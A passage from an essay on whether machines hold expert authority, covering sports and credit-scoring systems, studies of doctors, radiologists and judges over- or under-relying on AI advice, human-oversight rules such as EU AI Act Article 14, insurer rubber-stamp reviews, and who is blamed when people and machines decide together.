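Suppose a player faces 200 positions and has a 55% chance of matching the engine's move in each. The expected number of matches is 110, with a standard deviation of about 7. If the player matches 140 times, that is about 4.3 standard deviations above the expected number, which an honest player would reach roughly once in 100,000 tournaments. So many people play rated chess that this happens to an innocent player fairly often, so officials look for other evidence too. In 2019 FIDE took away Igors Rausis's grandmaster title after someone photographed him with a phone in a toilet during a tournament.

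Backgammon players give a program more authority than this. The Backgammon Masters Awarding Body grants titles, including grandmaster, largely on the basis of errors that the program eXtreme Gammon finds in a player's recorded matches. The program estimates what each possible move is worth and how much the player gave up by choosing another. The player's performance rating is

500 × average loss per decision

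so someone who gives up 0.008 points per decision has a rating of 4, which is about world class. A player can lose a match and still improve this rating. In chess, a norm depends on results against strong humans, but these backgammon titles depend on how closely a player agrees with a machine. If a player found a move that was truly better than the program's, the program would count it as an error.

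Goldman treats a credential as an appraisal by other experts, but in backgammon a program does most of the appraising for the grandmaster title. The program holds no title, yet it influences who becomes a grandmaster more than any grandmaster does.

Tennis has gone furthest in treating a machine's output as the decision. From 2006, players at big tournaments could challenge a line judge's call using Hawk-Eye, a system that uses several cameras to calculate where the ball landed. Collins and Evans complained in 2008 that Hawk-Eye's graphics hid its margin of error, which the makers put at 3.6 millimetres on average. Wimbledon replaced its line judges with electronic calls in 2025. Players mostly accept the electronic calls, perhaps because human judges made larger errors and the system's small errors apply to both sides.

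At the first Wimbledon without line judges, the All England Club also had to answer for a failure of the system that replaced them. An operator accidentally switched off part of it during a match between Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova and Sonay Kartal, and it made no call when a shot by Kartal landed clearly out. The umpire ordered the players to replay the point, and Pavlyuchenkova lost a game she should have won. The club apologised and changed the system so that operators could no longer switch off the tracking.

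### Credit scores and the SCHUFA ruling

Credit scores affect far more people than tennis calls do. A score estimates how likely someone is to repay a loan, and lenders often refuse applicants below some cut-off. The agency that calculates the score can claim it only supplies information, and the lender can claim it only followed the score.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A German woman whose loan application had failed had asked SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency, how it arrived at her score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weights secret, and argued that the bank made any decision. The court reasoned that if only the bank's decision counted, people would have no protection, because the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't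 calculated and SCHUFA wouldn't have to.

EU data protection law allows companies to make automated decisions with serious effects only in limited circumstances, such as with the person's explicit consent. The person can then usually ask for a human to step in, and can contest the result.

The SCHUFA ruling is probably the best legal support for the view that machines hold authority without a title. The court considered what settled the outcome in practice and ignored the formal division of labour. That reasoning would be hard to reconcile with the claim that a system is merely assistive because someone at a bank clicks "approve". But the court recognised the score's power in order to limit it, so SCHUFA gained duties rather than the rights a doctor gains when an institution recognises her authority.

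### Results that people can check

People can accept some results without trusting whoever produced them, whether that was a professor, a child or a program. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 works.

Checking a long mathematical proof used to be work that could take experts years. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of Kepler's conjecture, that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than a greengrocer's pile of oranges. After years of work, a panel of referees reported that they were 99% certain the proof was right but couldn't check all the computer calculations. Hales and a large team then rewrote it for proof assistants, programs that accept a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. They finished in 2014, which settled the remaining doubt.

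Lean, a proof assistant that many mathematicians now use, works on the same principle. A small part of the program, the kernel, checks every step, so a proof that passes can be relied on even if its source is unreliable. People must still trust the kernel. They must also confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means, because Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

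Cryptography provides a recent example. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature method that was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack, which effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Specialists could examine the attack itself, so no committee first had to decide whether a language model could be a cryptographer. Withdrawal was also fairly easy, since nobody had put HAWK into use.

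This is impressive influence, but not deference, which means acting on someone's judgment without checking it. When checking is easy, neither a machine nor a person needs expert standing. An unknown amateur with the same attack on HAWK would probably have got the same response. Mathematicians do defer to Lean's kernel, since they don't repeat its work by hand, but the kernel only applies rules that people wrote and can inspect.

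### Thermometers and consultants

An obvious reply to all these examples is that people are using the machines as instruments. A nurse who reads 39.5°C on a thermometer acts on the number without checking it, but nobody thinks the thermometer has expert standing. A senior hospital specialist, by contrast, can decide that the doctor who called her has asked the wrong question. She can also use a fact that nobody thought to put on the form, such as a recent trip abroad, and she has to explain herself if she gets it wrong.

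Line calling is similar to using a thermometer, since where a ball lands is a physical fact and someone else wrote the rule about what counts as out. IDx-DR is harder to classify. It resembles a thermometer in that its makers and the FDA chose the question and fixed the possible answers. But it gives a diagnosis and a recommendation, and a family doctor usually couldn't tell from the photographs whether it was right. In that respect, she relies on it much as she would on a consultant.

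Someone who holds the rival view can object that people call a machine an instrument as soon as it works. "Computer" was once a job title for people who did calculations for astronomers and engineers, and nobody now thinks of a pocket calculator as those workers' successor in the profession. If people call every judgment a measurement once a machine can make it, machines can never have expert standing.

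This objection seems right, and a better test is whether a person who did only the machine's task would have expert standing. The British radiographers who read screening mammograms have it. By that test, IDx-DR has a good deal of expert standing, and so would a mammography program that reported normal scans by itself.

But a person's standing is also more secure. American courts treat a doctor's licence as a kind of property, so a state normally has to give her notice and a hearing before taking it away. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Utah can end a company's agreement at any time and for any reason, and the company has no property right in it. A doctor's licence is also general, so she can take on new kinds of work as she gets better, while Doctronic would need the state's written approval to add a single drug.

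This may change. Utah showed its medical board slides that list "Physician Licensure" as one possible long-term model for medical AI, with a "digital residency" under state monitoring and continuing enforcement by the licensing division. The state also wanted the board's help with about 40 new pilot proposals. Human residents also start with limited permission under supervision, so Utah's stages might turn out to be a first step toward full professional standing rather than a substitute for it.

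Autonomous systems are still exceptions in medicine. The FDA had authorised 1,524 devices that use AI by March 2026, according to Blake, and only a handful of them make a diagnosis without a clinician. The view that machines already hold authority is much stronger for credit and sport, where institutions can compare thousands of outputs with what happened, because borrowers repay or default and balls land in or out. The makers of IDx-DR could similarly compare its outputs with graded photographs. Machines with this kind of authority are much harder to find for questions whose answers stay disputed, such as whether a client should settle a lawsuit.

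## Whether professionals follow machine advice too little or too much

Most AI in medicine and law still advises a person who has the final say. If the job requires more than a high test score, we would expect that person to improve the decision, because she has knowledge the machine lacks. If people distrust machines, we would expect her to ignore good advice. If machines already have authority without being formally recognized as experts, she may be approving whatever they produce.

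### How much weight advice deserves

Suppose a radiologist looks at a scan and thinks there is a 10% chance that the patient has a disease. An AI system then flags the scan, and it flags sick patients nine times as often as healthy ones. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in the light of new evidence, says

odds after the advice = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The odds of disease before the flag were 1 to 9 and the likelihood ratio is 9, so the odds afterwards are 1 to 1, or 50%. A radiologist who assumes the flag is only three times likelier in sick patients than in healthy ones gets odds of 3 to 9, or 25%. If treatment is worthwhile for anyone whose risk is above 30%, she will mistakenly leave this patient untreated.

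The calculation assumes that the AI's signal is independent of what the radiologist has already seen. Among patients whose scans look the same to her, the AI must still flag the sick nine times as often as the healthy. This assumption is often false because both rely on the same image. If a faint shadow led her to estimate 10% rather than 2%, and the AI flagged the scan because of the same shadow, she would be counting it twice. Goldman makes much the same point about a second expert who merely follows the first.

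Suppose that among scans that look like this one to the radiologist, the AI flags sick patients only three times as often as healthy ones. Then 25% is the right answer and 50% is too high. So a radiologist's final answer alone doesn't show whether she gave the advice too little weight. We also need to know how much the AI's evidence overlaps with hers.

### Radiologists with a program better than most of them

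Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tried to measure both. They had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's probabilities, and with and without the patient's clinical history. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

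The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists, yet seeing its predictions didn't make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced their error by about 4%. The AI didn't have the history, so the radiologists had useful information to add. A radiologist who combined the AI's evidence with her own perfectly would have been more accurate than 86% of the participants.

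To find out what went wrong, the researchers fitted an equation to the radiologists' answers:

log(odds after the advice) = b × log(likelihood ratio) + d × log(odds before it)

Someone who follows Bayes' rule has a b and a d of 1. Treating a ratio of 9 as 3 means b = 0.5, because 3 is the square root of 9. The radiologists had a b of 0.26 and a d of 0.88, which would move the reader in the example from 10% to only about 20%. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect.

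Giving the AI too little weight can't by itself explain why it sometimes made the radiologists worse, since even a small adjustment in the right direction is an improvement. In the model that fitted best, they also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, they raised their estimates on average, although they should have lowered them. These errors cancelled out what they gained when the AI was confident that a disease was absent. The radiologists therefore gave the AI too little weight in general but still let it mislead them on uncertain cases.

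The researchers conclude that hospitals would usually do better to give a case to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone than to a radiologist who can see the AI's answer. This may not hold for every tool, because the program they tested dated from 2019 and gave only probabilities. A program that marks the suspicious area lets a radiologist check whether it has marked the same shadow they noticed. About 48% of the participants improved with the AI. But neglect of the AI's advice doesn't seem limited to this experiment, because *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports that its participants also relied on their own first assessments when the AI was often more accurate.

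### Doctors with language models

The best-known trial of a language model as a doctor's adviser is now dated but still cited. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. The half who could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources scored 76% and the others scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%.

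The researchers wrote the prompts for GPT-4's solo run, and many of the doctors had little practice with it, so some doctors may have asked poor questions and received poor answers. Many readers concluded instead that doctors ignore good advice.

Later trials had better results. In *From Tool to Teammate*, the doctor and a customised GPT-4 assessed each case separately, and the model then described where they agreed and disagreed. These doctors scored 82% to 85% on average, against 75% for those with ordinary resources. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* tested 92 doctors on what to do next for a patient, and those with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 points higher than those without it. Doctors can evidently benefit from a model's advice, and how the two share their assessments matters a good deal.

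All of these were written cases. The largest tests on real patients come from a chain of clinics in Kenya, where an AI checks what clinicians type into patients' records and shows a red alert if something looks harmful. Clinicians there are mostly clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) covered 39,849 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool.

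*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomised trial at 16 of the clinics, which followed about 9,300 patients for two weeks. Expert reviewers preferred the notes and treatment plans of the officers with AI, but treatment failed for 2.2% of those officers' patients, compared with 2.0% of patients whose officers worked without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. Treatment rarely failed in either group, so even a trial this large could miss a modest benefit.

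The same trial has some of the clearest evidence of professionals following machine advice too little. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the AI's advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them. The officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57%, and ignored it in the rest. The panel considered the officers' response to the advice justified only 28% of the time.

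A study in Nigeria suggests why machine advice may improve paperwork without improving care. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had health workers write a plan for each patient and revise it after a language model commented on it. Academic doctors who read the notes preferred the revised plans, but doctors at the clinics, who examined the same patients themselves, saw little or no improvement. A model that sees only the notes can make them more consistent, but it can't detect what the health worker failed to write down.

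### Judges who overrule risk scores

Some American courts give judges a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime, and the judge may overrule it. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) studied these bail decisions. When judges overruled the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than if they had chosen which cases to overrule at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They seemed to use relevant facts the score left out, like the broken leg in Meehl's example, and to react less to shocking but uninformative details.

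However, professionals sometimes override a prediction for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied Virginia, which gave judges risk scores so that they could keep low-risk offenders out of prison. The scores rated young offenders as high risk, and judges were often lenient with them anyway. Prison use and reoffending didn't fall overall. But the scores don't measure what an offender deserves, and a judge may accept that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think he deserves a shorter sentence because of his age.

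Algorithms aren't always more accurate than professionals. In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, Kosuke Imai and colleagues found that giving judges risk scores didn't make bail decisions more accurate, and that following the scores alone would have made them less accurate. Risk scores use only a few facts about a defendant, so it is less surprising for a judge to outperform them than for a radiologist to outperform a good mammography program.

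### Following wrong advice

The opposite failure is automation bias, in which someone accepts a machine's answer that her own evidence should have led her to reject. Researchers usually test for it by planting errors in the machine's advice. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms to classify, along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the 40 main cases.

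| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 45% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The radiologists had first seen ten cases in which every suggestion was right, which probably encouraged them to trust the program even though it erred in 30% of cases, a much worse rate than that of the programs hospitals buy.

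Training in the weaknesses of AI doesn't seem to stop doctors from following its bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using language models critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73%, against 85% for the rest, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. If all of the loss came from the three cases with wrong advice, it averaged about 28 points on those cases. About 70% of the doctors in each group looked at the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

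Experiments with planted errors show that AI can mislead professionals, but not whether it harms patients overall. Both groups of doctors in the Pakistan experiment had AI advice, so it could not show how well they would have done without that advice. If an AI is right 95% of the time, a doctor who always follows it will be wrong less often than most doctors working alone.

Automation bias can also raise confidence without changing the decision. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's output. They sometimes changed a classification because the AI had pointed out something they had missed. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment, and they may not have looked at the image again.

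In ordinary practice it is hard to tell learning from automation bias. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed radiologists who used a program to look for blood clots in the lungs. They disagreed with it much less often over time, until the rate levelled off. They may have learned when the program was reliable, or they may have stopped checking it. They still seem to have had something to contribute, since follow-up scans were more likely to support them when they diagnosed a clot the program had missed than when they dismissed one it had flagged.

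### Whether doctors lose skill

A doctor who relies on AI may also get worse at working without it, and so less able to catch its mistakes. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen, and it often helps. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one randomised trial in which AI raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

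Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced an AI program in late 2021. The centres switched the program on or off according to the day. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before its introduction, and in 22.4% of those they did with the program off in the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

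This finding has other possible explanations, though news reports often described it as proof that AI makes doctors worse. The later patients were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. The researchers adjusted for age but couldn't adjust for everything. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the researchers didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting each bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. The number of examinations also rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been hurrying, as Venet Osmani argued in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025). The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas as before, so they were probably missing mostly smaller growths.

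A Norwegian trial removed the program altogether. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, had 13 doctors work without AI, then with it, and then without it again, over 5,013 examinations. They counted examinations that found a growth of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
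| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more growths with AI, but after adjustment for differences between patients, their results afterwards were about the same as before. The experienced doctors hardly changed. Their odds of finding a growth were 7% lower afterwards than before, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. For experienced doctors, the Norwegian result seems to rule out the 31% drop that the Polish figures imply, but a smaller loss is still possible. The two studies counted different things, and a year or so of use may be too short to wear down a skill built over decades. Nobody has yet followed doctors who trained with AI from the beginning.

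### Two different questions about working together

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone. The combination usually beat both when people were better than the AI, but it usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Losses were concentrated in decision tasks, and there were signs of gains in tasks that involved creating things such as text or images.

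Companies often advertise the first comparison, which shows that AI helps doctors. A rule that requires a doctor to approve an AI's decision depends on a different claim, that doctors improve the AI's decisions. The average result doesn't support that claim in cases where the AI is better. But the experiments dated from 2020 to mid-2023, and most participants couldn't talk to a patient or call a colleague, so they had fewer chances than a professional to discover information the machine lacked.

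Sarah Lebovitz, Hila Lifshitz-Assaf and Natalia Levina (2022) watched how radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital handled disagreement with AI. The programs could not explain their results. When a result differed from the radiologist's view, she became less certain and had to spend longer on the case. Only the lung cancer radiologists regularly worked out why they and the program disagreed, and used what they found. In the other two departments, which dealt with breast cancer and children's bone age, radiologists mostly dismissed the result or accepted it without understanding it.

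This fieldwork suggests that following AI too little and following it too much often have the same cause. A busy radiologist who can't find out why a program's answer differs from hers has to choose between the two, and either choice will sometimes be wrong. She needs time and a way to investigate the difference, because telling her to trust the program more, or to trust it less, would only replace one kind of mistake with the other.

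### Rules that require human oversight

Many laws nevertheless rely on a person's ability to catch a machine's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of algorithms used by governments. Some forbid decisions made solely by a machine. Others require that officials be free to overrule the machine, or that human involvement be "meaningful".

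Green argues that policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms fail in two ways. First, people mostly can't do what the policies ask, because they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong and often replace good advice with bad decisions. Second, the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt algorithms they shouldn't use at all. An agency can answer critics by saying that a human makes the final decision, and the vendor can say the same when something goes wrong. Green would require an agency to show in advance that the algorithm is suitable and that its proposed form of oversight works, with evidence from tests. The public would then have a chance to review the plan before adoption.

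His first argument fits much of the evidence on judges and radiologists, but it is too pessimistic about well-designed arrangements such as the one in *From Tool to Teammate*. His remedy also relies on officials to assess the tests properly. That is probably easier than spotting one bad output among thousands, because officials can spend months on it and compare results across many cases.

The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed rule of this kind. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many used in hiring, credit, education and medicine. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. For some uses of facial recognition to identify people, two competent people must separately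 confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Apart from that rule on identification, Article 14 doesn't require sign-off on every output, but it does require that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. The doctors in Pakistan had spent 20 hours learning about the weaknesses of language models and still followed planted errors, so awareness is unlikely to be enough. Article 14 would be more useful if it required developers to show that overseers catch a reasonable share of errors in tests.

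Article 14 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone it to December 2, 2027 for most high-risk systems, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

### Insurers' 1.2-second reviews

Human sign-off can become cursory when the reviewer's employer benefits from speed. In American health insurance, state laws have long required a doctor to review many refusals to pay for care on medical grounds. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported on a system at the insurer Cigna that compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of tests and treatments the company accepted for it. When they didn't match, the system passed the claim to a company doctor to refuse. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds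 on each. A former Cigna doctor said that he and his colleagues could sign off on 50 refusals in ten seconds without opening a patient's file.

Cigna replied that the system was simple sorting software, that it dealt with cheap tests and procedures, and that patients had already received the care. That makes the refusals less harmful, but the doctors still approved them without reviewing the claims.

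Reviewers may also have reasons not to disagree with an algorithm. The news site STAT reported in 2023 that a UnitedHealth subsidiary had set its staff a target of keeping patients' nursing-home stays within 1% of the length an algorithm predicted they would need. Patients' families are suing, and UnitedHealth denies that it used the algorithm to decide what to cover. An employee with such a target could formally overrule the algorithm, but she would miss the target if she did so often.

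States responded by requiring more of the reviewer. Under a California law in force since January 2025, only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary, and only after considering the patient's own history and circumstances. The California Medical Association, whose members lose income when insurers refuse claims, sponsored the law. Arizona's law, which took effect in mid-2026, requires the insurer's medical director to use independent judgment and not rely solely on someone else's recommendation.

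Both laws restrict refusals but let insurers approve claims automatically. That is sensible, because a wrongful approval rarely harms the patient. But neither law sets a minimum time for a review or requires an insurer to show that its reviewers ever catch a mistake. A regulator who inspected the records could at least see how long each review took.

### When a sign-off adds judgment

A reviewer can make an accurate system's decisions worse even if she catches most of its errors. Suppose a system makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. The reviewer corrects 70 of the errors, but she also overturns 2% of the 9,900 correct decisions, which is 198. After her review there are 228 wrong decisions, more than twice as many as before. She would reduce the number of errors only if she overturned fewer than 70 of the 9,900 correct decisions, or about 0.7%.

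Catching 70% may be optimistic too, because people are bad at finding things that rarely appear. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to look for particular objects in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the objects when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. As a system improves, its errors become rarer, so the person checking it is likely to miss a larger share of them.

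A sign-off adds judgment mainly when the reviewer has information that the system lacks, such as findings from a physical examination or a conversation with the patient. She also needs time to use that information and must be free to disagree. It helps if she records her own opinion before she sees the system's, since she can then tell whether she is adding to the system's evidence or repeating it. If she sees only what the system saw, for a second or two, and her employer discourages disagreement, her sign-off won't make the decision more accurate, though it may still be worth having because it gives the patient someone to complain to or sue.

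How often a reviewer disagrees with an AI system doesn't show how carefully they check its decisions. A doctor who approves everything may be careless, or the system may have made no mistakes. Airports test their screeners by inserting false images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags and recording whether the screeners notice. Regulators could require similar tests for anyone who approves AI decisions. In Utah, for example, Doctronic could mix plainly unsuitable renewals into the requests its physicians review, and report to the state how many of these the physicians approved.

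## Who is blamed when a person and a machine decide together

A doctor's sign-off gives an injured patient someone to sue, even if it adds nothing to the decision. Whether that is fair to the doctor depends on how much she could have done to prevent the injury. Some writers fear that nobody will be held responsible for what machines decide, while others fear that the person most closely involved will be blamed for all of it. Blame also affects patients who never sue, because a doctor who expects to be blamed for following a machine's advice may ignore it even when it is good.

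### Andreas Matthias and the responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The Responsibility Gap*, started from the old idea that people are responsible only for what they can foresee and control. With an ordinary machine, we blame the maker if it doesn't do what its manual promises, and the operator if they ignored the manual. Matthias argued that this way of assigning blame fails when a machine learns, because its behaviour then depends on its experience as well as on what its maker put into it.

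Programmers have less control over programs that learn. They can read the rules in a program like MYCIN and correct a bad one. A neural network contains numbers instead of readable rules, so its makers can test it but can't look up what it will do. They have even less control over a program that keeps learning in use. It has to try things to find out what works, so some of its mistakes are part of its normal operation. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a responsibility gap, meaning harms for which no person seems fairly to blame.

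One reply is that makers can foresee errors in general without foreseeing any particular one. A company whose program wrongly clears one patient in a thousand doesn't know which patients those will be, but it knows roughly how many, and it chose to sell the program anyway. The law also makes people pay for harm they didn't personally cause, as when an employer pays for an employee's carelessness. And most medical programs stop learning before they go on sale, so Matthias's most extreme case is still unusual in hospitals.

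These replies deal with compensation better than with blame. The philosopher John Danaher (2016) pointed out that people who have suffered a serious wrong often want a person who deserves it to be punished, and a payment from a company doesn't satisfy that want. He warned that they might pick a scapegoat.

### Madeleine Elish and the moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argued that people already take the blame for failures of automated systems they had little control over. She calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

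One of Elish's main cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris in 2009. Ice crystals blocked the tubes that measured the plane's airspeed. The autopilot couldn't work without that measurement, so it disconnected and the pilots had to fly the plane themselves. The plane also switched to a mode in which its computers no longer prevented a stall, the loss of lift that occurs when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle.

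One of the junior pilots pulled back on his stick, which raised the nose. The angle should have been about 3 degrees, and the plane would stall at 10. The angle soon reached 23. The other pilot was pushing his stick forward, but the sticks were designed so that neither pilot could feel what the other was doing. When the angle reached 41 degrees, the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the Atlantic four minutes and 20 seconds after the tubes froze, killing all 228 people on board.

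French investigators listed the design of the warnings, the pilots' training and the crew's actions among the causes. American news reports concentrated on the crew. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus had already recognised the problem with the tubes and begun to replace them, though not yet on this plane. Elish also criticises how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over, so if a crash follows the handover, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

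The pilots did make a basic mistake, and they had enough height to recover from it. Elish doesn't deny this, but she objects to treating it as the whole explanation. Her evidence is mainly headlines and official reports, which are a rather selective guide to who is held responsible for an accident. Air France and Airbus later stood trial for manslaughter in Paris, so the pilots weren't the only ones blamed.

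Elish gives a counterexample herself. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave at least six patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the press and plaintiffs blamed the machine and its manufacturer. Patients' pain was the technicians' only sign that anything was wrong. Also, by the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, months of inquiry had already pointed to the software. Operators are probably most at risk of unfair blame just after a dramatic accident, if they could see that something was wrong but not what to do about it.

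Not everyone who takes the blame for a machine's mistake is in a crumple zone. Courts have sanctioned lawyers for citing invented cases, but those lawyers could have looked up each case in minutes.

### Shared driving

In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman as she crossed a road in Arizona with her bicycle. Elish describes how the software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian. The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking, but this was off whenever Uber's software was driving. The safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, seemed to be looking down. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

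Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) studied how people divide blame between a person and a machine. Participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian while a main driver and a standby driver shared control. Either driver could be a person or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. When a person and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less.

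That last case closely resembles a failed sign-off, in which a machine makes a mistake and a person misses it. Awad and colleagues worried that juries would therefore be too lenient with the makers of faulty cars, and suggested that lawmakers should set safety standards instead of leaving them to courts. The experiment partly supports Elish, because people seem to pay less attention to the machine's mistake when the human also makes one, but they don't automatically blame the human.

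### How negligence law treats a doctor who uses AI

A patient who sues a doctor for negligence has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of care and that this caused an injury. American courts have traditionally based this standard on what other doctors usually do, with expert witnesses testifying for each side.

Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen (2019) worked out what this implies for a doctor who gets advice from an AI. They imagined a system that recommends a dose of a cancer drug, which may be the usual dose or an unusual one. The advice may be right or wrong, and the doctor may follow or reject it. That gives eight outcomes:

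| AI recommends | The advice is | If the doctor follows it | If the doctor rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | Right | No injury | Injury, and the doctor is liable |
| Usual care | Wrong | Injury, but no liability | No injury |
| Unusual care | Right | No injury | Injury, but no liability |
| Unusual care | Wrong | Injury, and the doctor is liable | No injury |

The doctor is liable in only two of the eight outcomes. In both, she departed from usual care and the patient came to harm. What the AI recommended makes no difference by itself. Price and colleagues concluded that a doctor is safest if she uses AI to confirm what she was going to do anyway. This wastes the advice in exactly the cases where it could improve on usual care. (They also urged doctors to learn when an algorithm applies and how much confidence to place in it, according to Ridley, in *4 steps for physicians to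 influence AI legal issues*.)

The table depends on what counts as usual care, which has become less settled since 2019. In 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence many judges, approved a new summary of medical malpractice law. It gives less weight to custom and lets a jury find that a common practice wasn't good enough. Courts don't have to adopt it. Using AI may also become part of usual care. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* describes an emerging argument that doctors could be negligent for ignoring a highly accurate tool that would have prevented an error. If courts accept this, a doctor who wrongly rejects unusual but correct advice will no longer be safe from liability, and the third row of the table will change.

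Doctors now also have some duties to check the tools. The AMA's *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care* discusses a federal rule that requires doctors to make reasonable efforts to prevent algorithms from discriminating against patients.

Makers have sometimes escaped liability through their contracts. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama over software that screened people for heart abnormalities. The developer wasn't liable, because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. This is close to what Elish describes, since a contract can protect the company by making the doctor responsible for the decision, however little the doctor could find out about the software.

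### Mock jurors and an unusual dose

Few cases about medical AI have reached a verdict, so researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors in hypothetical cases. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) used Price's cancer example. In March 2020, 2,060 American adults each read one version of a story in which an AI recommended either the usual dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or five times as much. The doctor followed or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. The researchers analysed 1,356 answers. Most of the participants they excluded had failed questions about the story.

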